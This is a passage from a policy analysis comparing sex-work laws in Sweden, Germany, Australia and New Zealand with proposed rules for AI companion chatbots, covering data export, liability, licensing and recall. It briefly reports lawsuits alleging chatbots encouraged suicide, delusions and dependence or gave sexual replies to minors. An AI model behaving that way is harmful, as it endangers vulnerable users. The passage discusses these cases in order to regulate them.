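Exporting a companion's data doesn't fully preserve how it behaves. 爱范儿 explains that a companion's personality depends on its written description, the language model, the system that selects old memories, and the safety rules. A chat log alone therefore can't determine what the companion would say next. A useful export would include the description and stored memories in a format that other apps can read, though the companion would still behave differently on another model. Character.AI said that users could export their data if it closed, but it did not promise that their characters could continue elsewhere.

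Users' records also need protection from the provider's creditors. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale of Character.AI's data. They say the data includes chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. A closure rule could let adult users choose between deletion and transfer to the new owner, and require deletion of minors' data unless they or their parents ask for a copy.

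Some users will need help from a person. Luka caused the crisis in 2023, but volunteer moderators of a Reddit community posted the links to suicide prevention lines. Chen Yu, a doctoral student who studies AI companionship, says in Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) that users recover only when other people acknowledge their distress. This is her view rather than a measured result, but staffing a helpline for a few months would cost a large provider little. A bankrupt provider may have no money for one, and Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. A law that relies on providers to pay would therefore have to make them set the money aside while they are still solvent.

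Slow closure has a drawback too, because it keeps a dangerous product available for longer. If an app encourages children to harm themselves, regulators should immediately cut off minors and offer them help. The case for a long notice period is strongest for adults who use a product that is only suspected of being bad for them.

### The argument that attachment is the harm

A supporter of prohibition could accept all the evidence of grief and still want the ban. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names emotional dependence among the risks that led to the Chinese rules. The supporter could argue that someone who cries for days after a service closes was already dependent on it, and that a later closure would have hurt them more. They could add that smokers also suffer when they quit, which few people consider a reason to keep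 smoking.

One user Sixth Tone interviewed, a woman surnamed Chen, partly supports this view. She had modelled a Doubao companion on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. Her use became an addiction and made her cling to the past. But the shutdown did not end the addiction. She moved the character to Maoxiang, paid to build another copy on a different platform, and said she would gladly pay to get the original back.

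Grief alone can't show whether a companion was good or bad for its user, because people grieve for both. When De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various things, the companion scored 64 out of 100 and a pet scored 75, but people don't treat grief for a pet as evidence against keeping pets. The case for prohibition would be stronger with evidence that people recover and then do better than before. The two-week trial by Zhao and colleagues offers slight support for this, but its participants knew the break would end, and hardly any of them had a companion to lose.

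The argument supports preventing new attachments much more strongly than ending existing ones. OpenAI shelved its planned adult mode before release, so no user had a relationship to lose. A legislature could similarly close a service to new customers but let existing ones stay. Luka did roughly this when it restored erotic role-play only for people who had joined before February 2023. The most dependent users would then keep the product, so they would still need an easy way to cut down or leave.

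## Should the law punish only one side of the transaction?

Client criminalisation punishes the buyer of sex, whom lawmakers consider the stronger party, and spares the seller. With AI companions and erotic chatbots, the customer is usually the weaker party, so the equivalent rule would punish the provider, not the user. Its effect would depend on how specific it is. If the rule forbids a particular behaviour, a company can redesign its product to comply. If it is so broad that no company can be sure of complying, those with the most to lose will probably leave the market first.

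### Why punish only the buyer?

Sweden's 1999 law came out of its policy on men's violence against women. *Hon vill bara att tiden ska gå* (Kaati, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), a report for Sweden's Gender Equality Agency, explains that lawmakers wanted to hold buyers responsible because they saw sellers as exploited by others. If selling were also a crime, a woman raped by a client would risk prosecution if she went to the police. Supporters of the law believe that if neither buying nor selling were a crime, nothing would hold back demand.

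Critics reply that punishing one side of a sale affects both. A buyer who fears arrest may refuse to give his name or insist on meeting somewhere isolated. Police who want to catch buyers also have to watch sellers.

With AI companions, the customer is the party at risk, so the closest Swedish precedent is the offence of procuring, which means promoting or improperly profiting from someone else's sale of sex. It carries up to four years in prison. The critics' point that targeting one side can also harm the other still applies. Italy's order against Replika's developer was addressed only to the company, but users lost the affectionate responses they had been getting from their companions.

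### Sweden's streets and websites

Ash Regan, a member of the Scottish Parliament, tried to bring the Swedish model to Scotland. Her *Evidence Review Paper for the Criminal Justice Committee* (2025) says that Swedish street prostitution fell by about half after 1999 and has not returned to its earlier level. The law may well have contributed, but mobile phones and the internet spread in the same years, and Kaati and colleagues report that nearly all prostitution in Sweden is now arranged online. Regan argues that the growth of online advertising is worldwide, so it doesn't show that the law failed. That is fair, but the same change probably explains some of the fall in street prostitution.

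Surveys of buyers don't settle the matter either. Regan cites a figure showing that 9.4% of Swedish men have ever paid for sex, the lowest share in the Nordic region, and Kaati and colleagues give 9.6%. A man who paid once in 1990 counts towards this figure for life, so it changes slowly after any new law. Some men may also be less willing to admit to paying for sex once it is a crime. It would be better to compare the share of men who paid in the past year, before and after the ban, with the same figures from a country that kept its law.

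The online market is large. Kaati and colleagues found 46 websites advertising sex for money in Sweden and collected more than 13,000 profiles from the 34 busiest between May and July 2025. One person can have several profiles, so this isn't a count of sellers. The biggest sites each had an estimated 30,000 to 150,000 Swedish visitors a month, and buyers had left about 30,000 reviews. Kaati and colleagues describe the market as growing, but say their new method makes comparison with earlier counts difficult. These numbers also don't show how big the market would be without the law.

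Promoting prostitution is illegal in Sweden, but the authorities struggle to close the websites that do so because the servers may be in other countries. This is probably the most useful Swedish finding for AI, since a foreign companion app would present the same problem.

### Northern Ireland, France and the Scottish vote

Northern Ireland also made it an offence to buy sex, and its Department of Justice published a review of the law in 2019. Critics told the Scottish Parliament's Criminal Justice Committee that assaults on sex workers had risen by 225%. Regan traces that figure to reports on UglyMugs.ie, an app that sex workers use to warn one another about clients. Reports can rise because more people use the app, and she correctly notes that the review treated the figures as inconclusive. But the review also found no evidence that the law had reduced demand.

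A 2021 study by Backus and Nguyen found that online activity in Northern Ireland dipped briefly and then recovered, and estimated that sexual assaults on women rose by 10 to 22%. Regan objects that this estimate comes from a model of unreported crime, which the researchers could not check against a survey of victims. She adds that police had barely enforced the law, so it is unlikely to have changed sexual violence across the whole population. If so, we can also learn little from Northern Ireland about how well an enforced law would work.

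After France banned buying sex in 2016, the medical charity Médecins du Monde surveyed sex workers and reported more violence and poverty. According to Regan, the charity recruited them through organisations that opposed the law, began interviewing only three months after the law took effect, and relied on people's memories of life beforehand. Sex workers then challenged the law at the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled unanimously against them on 25 July 2024 in *M.A. and Others v. France*.

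*Sweden, Sex Work, Screens* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) suggests a narrower reading of the ruling than Regan's, who treats it as proof that the charity's evidence failed. The judges accepted that the law interfered with sex workers' private lives. They did not find the law harmless, because they could not tell whether the law or the conditions of selling sex had caused the harm. They gave France wide discretion because European countries disagree about prostitution.

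The review by Platt and colleagues linked repressive policing to three times the odds of violence, and campaigners told the committee that criminalising either side triples violence. Regan's best criticism is that the figure concerns the policing of sellers. The review included 21 studies from Canada and Sweden, but most of the Canadian data predated Canada's 2014 law against buyers, and the one Swedish study measured no outcomes. The figure therefore can't show what happens when police pursue only clients.

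Most of her rebuttals show only that critics have not proved harm, not that the law is safe. She faults their studies for lacking a comparison from before the law, but her own figure for Swedish buyers lacks one too. Neither side's claim about sellers' safety is well supported.

The Scottish committee also found the evidence contested, and its members split four to four, although all of them regarded prostitution as violence against women and children (Scottish Parliament, 2026). National Ugly Mugs, a sex worker safety charity, welcomed the committee's unanimous criticism that Regan had not properly addressed genuine concerns about the bill (*NUM's Statement on the Stage 1 Report for the proposed 'Prostitution' bill*, 2026).

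Ash Regan's Unbuyable Bill would have punished buyers with up to 12 months in prison or a fine, and repealed the soliciting offences that apply to sellers. The Scottish Parliament rejected it by 64 votes to 54 on 3 February 2026 (Quick, 2026, *Response to Ash Regan's Unbuyable Bill falling*). The Herald reports that Labour and the Conservatives supported it, while the Greens, the Liberal Democrats and most of the governing Scottish National Party voted against. The vote did not settle whether punishing buyers works. The government's objection was mainly practical. Ministers disliked the drafting and thought too little time remained to fix it, according to Wilson (2026) in *MSPs vote down Ash Regan's prostitution bill*.

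### Sweden's rule for sex bought at a distance

Sweden's original offence required a "temporary sexual relation". Courts probably could not have applied those words to a webcam show, because a criminal law has to make clear in advance what it forbids (Ullberg and Jonsson, 2025, *New rules on the purchase of sexual acts making acts performed remotely*). Parliament therefore changed the wording, with effect from 1 July 2025.

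The new text in Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i brottsbalken* (2025) makes it an offence to get a person to perform or submit to a sexual act for payment, mainly to take part in the act or have it shown to you. The maximum penalty is still one year in prison. The procuring offence now covers remote acts as well. The government reasoned that someone who performs on a webcam can feel as exposed as someone who meets a client, since the buyer can save the recording and spread it.

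The offence covers only some paid sexual content. Justitieutskottet's *Skärpt syn på sexuella kränkningar, bedrägerier mot äldre och brott med kön*, a report by the Swedish parliament's justice committee, sets out two limits. First, the payment must have caused the act. Someone who orders a video or pays for a particular act during a live show may commit the offence, but someone who buys a finished film or subscribes to a performer's account does not. Second, the buyer must see the act, so phone sex and sexual text chat without pictures remain legal to buy. The Government of Sweden's *A stronger protection against sexual violations* (2025) adds that the buyer need not watch live.

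Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that Swedish performers expected the law to make their work more dangerous. EDRi's *Sweden further cracks down on sex workers* (2025), written by two sex workers' rights groups, warned of a chilling effect in Sweden and abroad. Verfassungsblog's essay argues that the French ruling would not protect Sweden's new rule, because no other European country has one and because online performers appear to work by choice. It cites a 2017 study to support the claim about choice. The harms it describes, including searches of sellers' homes and lost income, are mostly predictions, and there seem to be no measured results yet. The Deep Dive's *Is Sweden’s Ban A Start On OnlyFans Crackdown?* reports that OnlyFans switched off interactive services for Swedish users, and that police and prosecutors had yet to work out how to apply the law.

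Swedish law almost certainly doesn't cover AI performers. The offence requires the buyer to induce "a person" to perform the act, and software isn't a person. A Swedish court could hardly extend the word to software, since parliament had to amend the law because courts could not extend the previous wording. The procuring offence would not apply to the provider for the same reason. Much of what companion apps sell is text or voice, which the law doesn't cover even when a human provides it.

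Cases that mix human and AI performers are harder. Suppose a customer orders a live video from what he believes is an AI character, but a woman performs it behind a digital mask. She has performed a sexual act for money, but he did not mean to buy one from a person, so he probably lacks the necessary intent. The company that hired her might still be guilty of procuring. In the opposite case, a subscriber orders a clip from a human performer and receives an AI-generated one. Nobody has performed the act, but Sweden also punishes attempts, so a prosecutor might try to charge him with one. A legislature that wants to regulate AI performers would do better to write a separate rule for providers than to adapt an offence meant for buyers.

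### Connecticut and the GUARD Act

Lawyers described one such rule, in Connecticut, as much stricter than the version that became law. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) reported that nobody could offer a companion to a minor if it was reasonably foreseeable that the companion "is capable of" romantic or sexual interaction, encouraging self-harm, or several other behaviours. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) repeated this in September in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. But the act that the governor signed on 27 May, Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), contains no such test. The Senate had amended the bill on 21 April, so the description probably comes from an earlier draft.

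The two versions would have very different effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a companion sends a sexual reply to one in a million messages from teenagers, who send it two million messages a day. It would send about two forbidden replies a day. Because it is capable of sending them, the company could not offer it to teenagers at all under the earlier wording, however good its filters were. DLA Piper thought such a test might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. California's governor had vetoed a similar bill in 2025 for that reason.

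Compliance with the enacted law depends on what the company did to prevent the replies. From 1 January 2027, a provider that knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18 must have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to stop the listed behaviour. Two bad replies a day would not in themselves break the law. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* says that "reason to believe" may oblige companies to notice clues about a user's age, such as a mention of homework.

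The weak point is that the Act does not define "industry standards", so a poor filter may meet them if every other company's filter is just as poor. A regulator could close this gap by publishing a test that filters have to pass.

For adults, the Act requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and forbids companions to claim to be human, but it doesn't prohibit erotic chat. It probably covers general assistants that remember their users, because the definition depends partly on whether a chatbot can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A company that only supplies the underlying model for someone else's app is generally exempt. Another part of the Act, in force since 1 October 2026, requires any company that sells AI subscriptions to tell customers beforehand whether it may remove features. Replika's subscribers had no such notice in 2023, though notice would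 not have restored the feature they lost.

The federal GUARD Act would go further. It would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, but the full Senate had still not voted on it by 29 June. That day, the technology policy think tank ITIF objected in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that the bill defines companions by features that useful tutors and coaches share, such as showing empathy and asking personal questions. Civil liberties groups also consider the language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary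 advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

Covington, a law firm, notes that the bill's prohibition covers companies that act knowingly or with reckless disregard. This protects a company that could not have foreseen the problem, but it can also discourage testing. If a company tests its chatbot with simulated thirteen-year-old users and finds sexual replies, it has created evidence that it knew about the problem. A competitor that never ran the tests can plead ignorance, although a court might consider that failure reckless. Legislators could remove much of the incentive to avoid testing by requiring it of every provider.

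### What a claimant must prove

Injured users can sue under existing law. The mother of the Florida teenager who killed himself did so, and in May 2025 the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let her product liability claims continue where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than ideas expressed in its conversations. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the boy's death.

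The requirements vary between American states, but the main routes look roughly like this:

| Route | Who can use it | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The injured user or the family | The app counts as a product, its design was unreasonably dangerous (often, that a safer one was feasible), and the design caused the injury |
| Failure to warn | The injured user or the family | The company should have known of the risk, gave no adequate warning, and a warning would have prevented the injury |
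| Consumer protection | A state attorney general, sometimes customers | The company misled or unfairly treated customers, usually without proof that it injured a particular person |
| Connecticut's rule for minors | The state attorney general | The company knew or had reason to believe that the user was a minor, and its safeguards fell short of industry standards |
| GUARD Act offences, if Congress passes them | Federal prosecutors | The company acted knowingly or with reckless disregard |

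Causation is usually the hardest part of an injury claim. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 in every 100,000 users would kill themselves in a year without an app, and that the app raises this to 15. The app has then caused 5 of the 15 deaths. A civil court asks whether the app more likely than not caused the death in the case before it, and on statistics alone the chance is only one in three. All 15 families would lose, including the five whose relatives died because of the app. A family could win on statistics alone only if the app more than doubled the risk.

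Families therefore depend on evidence about the individual, especially chat logs. A log in which a chatbot encourages suicide can be powerful evidence. There is no comparable evidence when someone slowly stops seeing friends over two years of pleasant conversation, and American courts seldom award damages for emotional harm without a physical injury. So the threat of lawsuits gives a provider a strong reason to fix its handling of suicidal users and a much weaker reason to reduce dependence. Europe may become more favourable to claimants because the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and medically recognised psychological harm.

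State attorneys general can avoid part of the causation problem. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The safety claim is probably easier to prove, because it depends on what OpenAI told the public and whether that was true. Winning it might change the company's advertising more than its product.

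### Redesign or withdrawal?

A company facing a penalty will compare what the service earns with what it expects to pay. In an invented example, three companies each offer a companion that could lead to $3 million a year in fines and damages. The first makes a general assistant and earns $1 million from companionship, so it drops the feature. The second runs a dedicated app that earns $20 million. It can cut its expected penalties to $500,000 by spending $1 million on better safeguards, so it redesigns the app. The third is abroad and has no assets that a court could seize, so it changes nothing.

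On this reasoning, companies that earn little from companionship and have a lot to lose elsewhere would leave the market first. They may also be the more careful ones, since a large company with a reputation to protect has more reason to invest in safety. If so, the remaining users would have worse products to choose from.

Companies' actions so far fit this fairly well. Doubao and Qwen, for which companions were a sideline, removed custom characters altogether. OnlyFans reportedly cut off interactive services in Sweden rather than try to separate legal requests from illegal ones. Character.AI, which depended on companionship, kept its adult service but responded to legal pressure by ending open-ended chat for minors, the group in the lawsuits it was facing. Even then, it removed the feature for minors rather than making it safer. But journalists are more likely to report removals like these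 than a quiet improvement to a filter.

Withdrawal can be the result a law is meant to produce, as when a company stops offering thirteen-year-olds a product that is dangerous for them. It is a worse result for adults, who may lose a companion that did them no harm.

Penalties are also less effective when a company can't pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, though it says the platform will continue under a new owner. Anyone who wins damages from a bankrupt company usually has to share what is left with its other creditors. A legislature could require providers to carry liability insurance, which would give injured users someone to collect from. Insurers would also have a reason to charge providers of dangerous apps more.

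Companies are most likely to redesign their apps under rules that forbid particular behaviour, such as sexual chat with a user the company has reason to think is a minor, and that protect companies whose apps pass a published test. Nine of the twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compare take effect in 2027, so researchers can test this. They could open test accounts in states with and without such laws before 1 January 2027 and repeat the same conversations six months later. They should also record which apps have left each state, because the average for the remaining apps could change just because the best or worst apps have left.

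## Is licensing better than ordinary law?

Licensing lets a government check a business before it harms anyone, but protects only people in the licensed part of the market. In Germany and Queensland, most sex workers seem to have stayed outside it. New South Wales and New Zealand rely mainly on ordinary law, and their results look somewhat better, though the comparisons are weak. Licensing could reach a larger share of AI companions because most people get their apps from two stores. Deciding what a company should have to prove about its companion to get a licence is harder than reaching the market.

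### Germany's Prostitute Protection Act

Germany legalised brothels in 2002, and on 1 July 2017 the Prostitute Protection Act added a permit system. Anyone who wants to sell sex must first attend a talk about health, which covers infections, contraception, drugs and protection from violence but doesn't include a medical examination. The person then takes proof of attendance to a registration office for an interview about legal rights, duties and sources of help. The official should also look for signs that someone is forcing the person to work. If the official finds none, the office issues a certificate that lasts two years, or one year for people under 21.

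Businesses need a separate permit. The authorities check the criminal records of the operator and staff and inspect the premises, which must have emergency buttons and separate rooms for sleeping. Condoms are compulsory everywhere. A person who works without registering risks a fine of up to €1,000, according to the Coalition Against Trafficking in Women (CATW), which campaigns against the sex trade.

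The government asked KFN, a criminological research institute in Lower Saxony, to evaluate the Act. The work ran from July 2022 to April 2025 and produced a final report of almost 700 pages, according to Rathaus Bremen (2025). KFN's *Evaluation des ProstSchG* (2025) reports surveys of 2,350 sex workers, 824 officials, 274 business operators and 3,470 clients. Sex workers could answer in simple German or in 16 other languages, online or on paper. The researchers also held 55 interviews.

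KFN's *Central findings* reports significant signs that the Act had largely achieved its aims, especially in telling sex workers about their rights and health risks. It concludes that conditions in licensed brothels have probably improved. Sex workers who had been through the two interviews rated the staff about 4.5 out of 5 for respectfulness. But registration rarely identified trafficking victims. One likely reason is that officials in some small municipalities handle very few cases and so have little experience. Of the officials who conduct the registration interviews, 36% had received neither preparation nor further training.

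These results don't establish that the Act caused an improvement. KFN had too little data from before 2017 for a proper comparison, and the pandemic closed much of the trade in between. The interview ratings also came only from people who had attended. On the scale used for the other studies, the claim that the Act improved working conditions is disputed.

### Who stays outside the German system?

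Germany had about 32,300 registered sex workers at the end of 2024, down from 40,400 at the end of 2019, according to official statistics reported by osna.fm. Nobody knows how many work unregistered. CATW gives a range of 90,000 to 400,000 for all sex workers, which would put the registered share between 8% and 36%. A parliamentary question published by the Bundestag (2023) also gives an estimate of "up to" 400,000.

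The count of businesses has the same problem. Doña Carmen, a sex workers' rights group in Frankfurt, points out that lawmakers assumed in 2016 that Germany had 11,700 businesses, but there were 2,250 valid permits at the end of 2024. Some of the missing 9,450 may operate illegally, some may have closed, and the 2016 figure may have been too high.

KFN asked people why they had not registered, and 506 answered. They could give several reasons:

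| Reason for not registering | Share |
|---|---|
| Don't want an office to have a record of their sex work | 45% |
| Fear that the office won't protect their data | 35% |
| Fear that other people may find out | 31% |
| Don't expect anyone to check | 11% |
| Can't meet the requirements | 11% |
| Registration costs too much | 8% |

Privacy therefore matters much more than money. Some people can't register at all, for example because of immigration law, so they miss the advice the Act was supposed to give them.

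Companies that provide AI companions have no comparable reason to stay off a register, which favours licensing them. The German experience is a stronger argument against making users register, because someone who hides an AI companion from their family would probably react to an official list much as these sex workers did.

### Objections from both sides

CATW argues that KFN recruited its sex workers mostly through groups that favour decriminalisation, brothel owners' associations and advertising sites, and so missed the people in the worst situations. The figures on nationality support part of this. Only 17% of registered sex workers are German, but about 45% of KFN's sample had no foreign nationality. The sample also included unregistered workers, whose nationalities nobody knows, and KFN says it can't judge how representative the sample is. CATW also cites an estimate that at least half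 of the sample is compromised. The estimate is based on unusually high response rates and on who distributed the survey. These are reasons for suspicion, but they don't show that the answers were false.

CATW's more useful criticism is about registration. It says the evaluation records cases in which officials issued certificates to women they recognised as trafficked. Some officials assumed the woman would simply get a certificate in another city, and others feared the trafficker would punish her if she came back without one. An official who suspects trafficking can't do much about it if refusing the certificate is the best option available.

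Doña Carmen's *Gegen-Evaluation zur KFN-Evaluation des Prostituiertenschutzgesetzes* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. About 90% of the sex workers surveyed described their health as good or satisfactory, and only about 8% belonged to the most vulnerable group. Doña Carmen argues that the dangers that were supposed to justify the Act are therefore small or absent. But if CATW is right about the sample, these figures are too optimistic, so Doña Carmen can't rely on them without defending the survey.

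Doña Carmen's account of business permits is more persuasive. Nearly 20% of the applications that authorities processed ended in refusal, withdrawal or revocation, mostly because building law did not allow a brothel at that address. Other applicants gave up during the process. Doña Carmen thinks this pushes sex workers into informal places where they are less safe. A permit system can therefore exclude businesses for reasons unrelated to the harm it is meant to prevent.

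LSVD+, an association for queer people, also wants to abolish the Act. *Evaluation des Prostituiertenschutzgesetzes vorgelegt* (LSVD+, 2025) argues that registration doesn't protect sex workers and that the state should offer them advice and health care without requiring them to register. CATW and LSVD+ agree on little else, but both think registration fails to stop exploitation. KFN's finding that registration seldom identifies victims supports this view.

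On 25 November 2026 an expert commission chaired by Tillmann Bartsch, who had co-written the KFN evaluation, proposed changes. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Prostituiertenschutzgesetz* (2026) reports that the commission wants a minimum age of 21 and penalties for clients of unregistered sex workers. According to Hog (2026), in *Kommission für Prostituiertenschutz*, the operators of the brothels concerned would also face penalties, but the workers would not. The commission also wants to make registration easier.

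*Stellungnahme Expertenkommission* (2026), by the clients' lobby Initiative Kundschaft pro Sexarbeit, describes the 51 proposals in more detail. Registration would be free and valid nationwide, with better data protection, and a public register would list licensed businesses and platforms. A client would commit an offence only if he could have recognised that the worker was unregistered. The lobby has an obvious interest in the matter, but it is right that a certificate, or the lack of one, doesn't prove whether a worker consented or was coerced.

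The commission is trying to make the licensed market easier to enter and the unlicensed one riskier to buy from. For AI, the risk of dealing with unlicensed services should fall on app stores and payment companies, not on users.

### Sydney, Melbourne and Queensland

In Australia, New South Wales decriminalised most sex work in 1995, while Victoria licensed brothels and Western Australia kept much of the trade illegal. The Law and Sexworker Health (LASH) study compared the three state capitals, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Harcourt and colleagues reported in 2010 that health programmes reached sex workers best in Sydney. In Melbourne, outreach workers could visit licensed brothels but had much more trouble reaching unlicensed ones. The LASH report *The Sex Industry in New South Wales* (2012) advised the state not to introduce licensing, because it always leaves an unlicensed group behind.

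The result fits the German one, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. LASH compared three cities that also differ in health budgets, policing and migrant populations, and did not follow them through a change in the law. Better outreach should improve health, but it isn't direct evidence that health is better.

Queensland began licensing brothels around 2000. The Queensland Law Reform Commission's *A decriminalised sex-work industry for Queensland* (2023) found that only about a tenth of the trade took place in the state's 20 or so licensed brothels. Much of the rest was legal, because a person could sell sex alone without a licence. But two people could not legally work from the same flat, so the system discouraged a simple safety precaution among those outside the licensed brothels.

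The commission recommended decriminalisation, and Queensland abolished its licensing system in 2024, a year after Victoria ended its own. This shows that two governments with long experience of licensing lost confidence in it, but not whether sex workers are now safer. Both reforms are recent enough for researchers to start measuring that.

### New Zealand's ordinary law

New Zealand's 2003 Act created a Prostitution Law Review Committee to examine its effects, and the committee reported in 2008. The number of sex workers in Christchurch, where researchers had counted them before the reform, hardly changed, from 375 in 1999 to 392 in 2006. Opponents had predicted that the trade would grow. In a survey of 772 sex workers for the committee, about 65% said it had become easier to refuse a client. The committee concluded that most people in the trade were better off.

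It found less improvement in violence, which most of the workers thought the law could do little about. It also had no comparison country, and its findings about change depended on people's memories. The sex workers' organisation had nominated some of the committee's members. The Christchurch count is good evidence against a large boom in that city, but the rest mainly shows that the people asked had favourable opinions of the law.

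The Act also bars migrants on temporary visas from selling sex, and the government can deport those who do. These migrants can't safely complain about a violent client or a dishonest manager, as citizens can. The immigration rule has given New Zealand a small two-tier market of its own, even though the country doesn't license sex workers.

New Zealand's system is best described as ordinary law with a few special rules. Anyone who runs a brothel with more than four workers needs a certificate, which courts refuse to people with certain convictions. The Act also requires safer sex and gives workers the right to refuse any client.

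Decriminalizing sex work succeeded partly because it ended the fear of arrest. That benefit can't carry over to AI companies, which have mostly operated legally from the start.

### When does licensing reduce total harm?

The share of users on licensed services can matter more than how safe those services are. In an invented example, a country has a million users of AI companions, and under ordinary law 25 of every 1,000 suffer serious harm in a year. Licensing lowers the rate to 10 per 1,000 on licensed services but raises it to 40 on unlicensed ones, because careful companies have left the unlicensed market and the rest hide from the authorities.

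| System | Harmed on licensed services | Harmed on other services | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | None | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Licensing, 30% of users on licensed services | 3,000 | 28,000 | 31,000 |
| Licensing, 90% of users on licensed services | 9,000 | 4,000 | 13,000 |

Licensing prevents 12,000 cases of harm if 90% of users are on licensed services, but adds 6,000 if only 30% are. A regulator who looked only at licensed services would see the same low rate of harm, 10 per 1,000, in both cases.

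The break-even share is the extra harm on unlicensed services (40 − 25 = 15) divided by the gap between unlicensed and licensed services (40 − 10 = 30), which gives 50%. If unlicensed services stayed at 25 per 1,000, licensing would help at any share. Even with 30% of users on licensed services, the total would fall to 20,500. The argument about two-tier markets therefore depends on whether licensing makes unlicensed services more dangerous, which it can do through rules like Queensland's against sharing a flat.

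Compliance costs affect the share because many of them don't depend on a company's size. If a licence requires a study that costs $3 million, a provider with 10 million users pays 30 cents per user, while one with 20,000 pays $150, probably more than it earns from each. The small provider will close, move abroad or carry on without a licence. The large one gains protection from new competitors, so it may support the rule.

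Reducing the paperwork for small providers while keeping the most important safety duties would be safer than exempting them. New Zealand exempts small brothels from the operator's certificate, but a small AI company can have thousands of customers, unlike two sex workers who share a flat. An exemption could also cover the fringe sites that try to attract young users, because those sites are small too.

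The other way to increase the share is to make a licence worth having. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, proposes requiring Apple and Google, which distribute the vast majority of apps to American users, to remove apps that break the rules from their American stores. A provider removed from both stores would lose its easiest route to most customers, whereas a German sex worker can find clients without a certificate. This is the best reason to expect licensing to work better for AI companions than it has for sex work, although removal from the stores would not affect websites or models that users run themselves.

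### Approval before launch

Bernstein wants regulators to treat AI companions somewhat like medicines. Before launch, a company would have to show that its product stays within safety limits, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. American regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. Bernstein would base the decision on the software's effect on health instead, which would cover companions that aren't sold as treatment.

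Her strongest argument is about competition. A company that makes its companion less addictive may lose users to one that doesn't. A rule that binds every provider removes that disadvantage, as safety standards did for cars.

But some of the three things a company would have to demonstrate are harder to test than others. Testers can check whether a chatbot encourages suicide by running thousands of simulated conversations, whereas they would have to follow people for months to find out whether it displaces human relationships. The two-week trial by Zhao and colleagues found an effect on loneliness of about 0.1 SD. A trial that can reliably detect an effect of that size needs roughly 1,570 people in each of two groups, by the usual formula. The companies would also have to keep the model unchanged during the trial, or the result would apply to a version no longer in use.

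Bernstein presents the harm as more certain than the trials justify, for example when she says that companions accelerate the loneliness epidemic. A demanding approval test would still make sense if the danger were uncertain but large. It would then matter how long approval took and whether lonely adults had alternatives in the meantime.

In the United States, requiring a permit for a chatbot would also face a constitutional challenge, because courts are especially hostile to rules that require the government's permission before someone may speak. Bernstein argues that flattery and humanlike design are product functions, not speech, and notes that the courts that have considered companions so far declined to treat their output as protected speech. The argument is plausible for a feature such as a reward for daily use, but less convincing for flattery, which consists of words.

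The European Union has a milder version of approval before launch. Rauh and colleagues propose that the EU's AI Act class services with "a significant relationship-forming potential" as high-risk. A provider would have to assess the dangers, arrange human oversight and adopt safety measures before offering the service, and report incidents afterwards. But for most high-risk systems, the provider checks its own compliance and doesn't need an authority's permission. This costs less than a licence, so more companies are likely to comply, but it relies heavily on their honesty until someone inspects them.

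The European Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list only within areas that the Act already names, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Companionship isn't one of them, so unless lawyers can fit it into an existing area, the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act.

### Recall

Approval before launch does nothing about companions people already use, so Bernstein calls recall the most urgent tool. An authority could take a dangerous product off the market until the company fixed it. In other industries, companies carry out most recalls voluntarily because they know the regulator could order one. Car makers now fix some defects with remote software updates, and a provider could change a chatbot the same way, without any action by the user.

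Regulators need information to decide when to recall a product. Bernstein proposes requiring providers to report harmful incidents and changes in how people use their products, such as the hours they spend with a companion. Providers already collect much of this data for advertising and training, so the added burden should be moderate. The reports could also give lawmakers the evidence they lack about heavy users.

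This approach creates less of a two-tier market than licensing does, because a new provider doesn't need permission to start. The burden falls mainly on providers whose products turn out to be dangerous. But some users are hurt before the authority acts, and it can recall only the products it knows about.

The other risk is distress among users, as happened with Replika's 2023 update, which was technically a remote change of this kind. Car owners rarely mind new braking software, but an update that alters a companion's personality changes what the user values. Bernstein acknowledges such distress and sees it as a reason to act early, before more people become attached. For existing users, a recall should remove the dangerous behaviour and leave the rest of the companion alone where possible. For instance, if a chatbot encourages self-harm, the provider can fix that without making the chatbot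 cold.

Bernstein also argues that proposals to bar minors from companions are recalls rather than bans, because a company can redesign its product and bring it back. Whether this is true depends on the law's wording. If a law forbids chatbots that encourage self-harm, a company can fix the fault and return. But a company can't fix its product in this way if the law forbids any chatbot that simulates companionship. It can return only with a different kind of product, which amounts to a ban for a teenager who wants a companion.

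### China's mixture of approval and conduct rules

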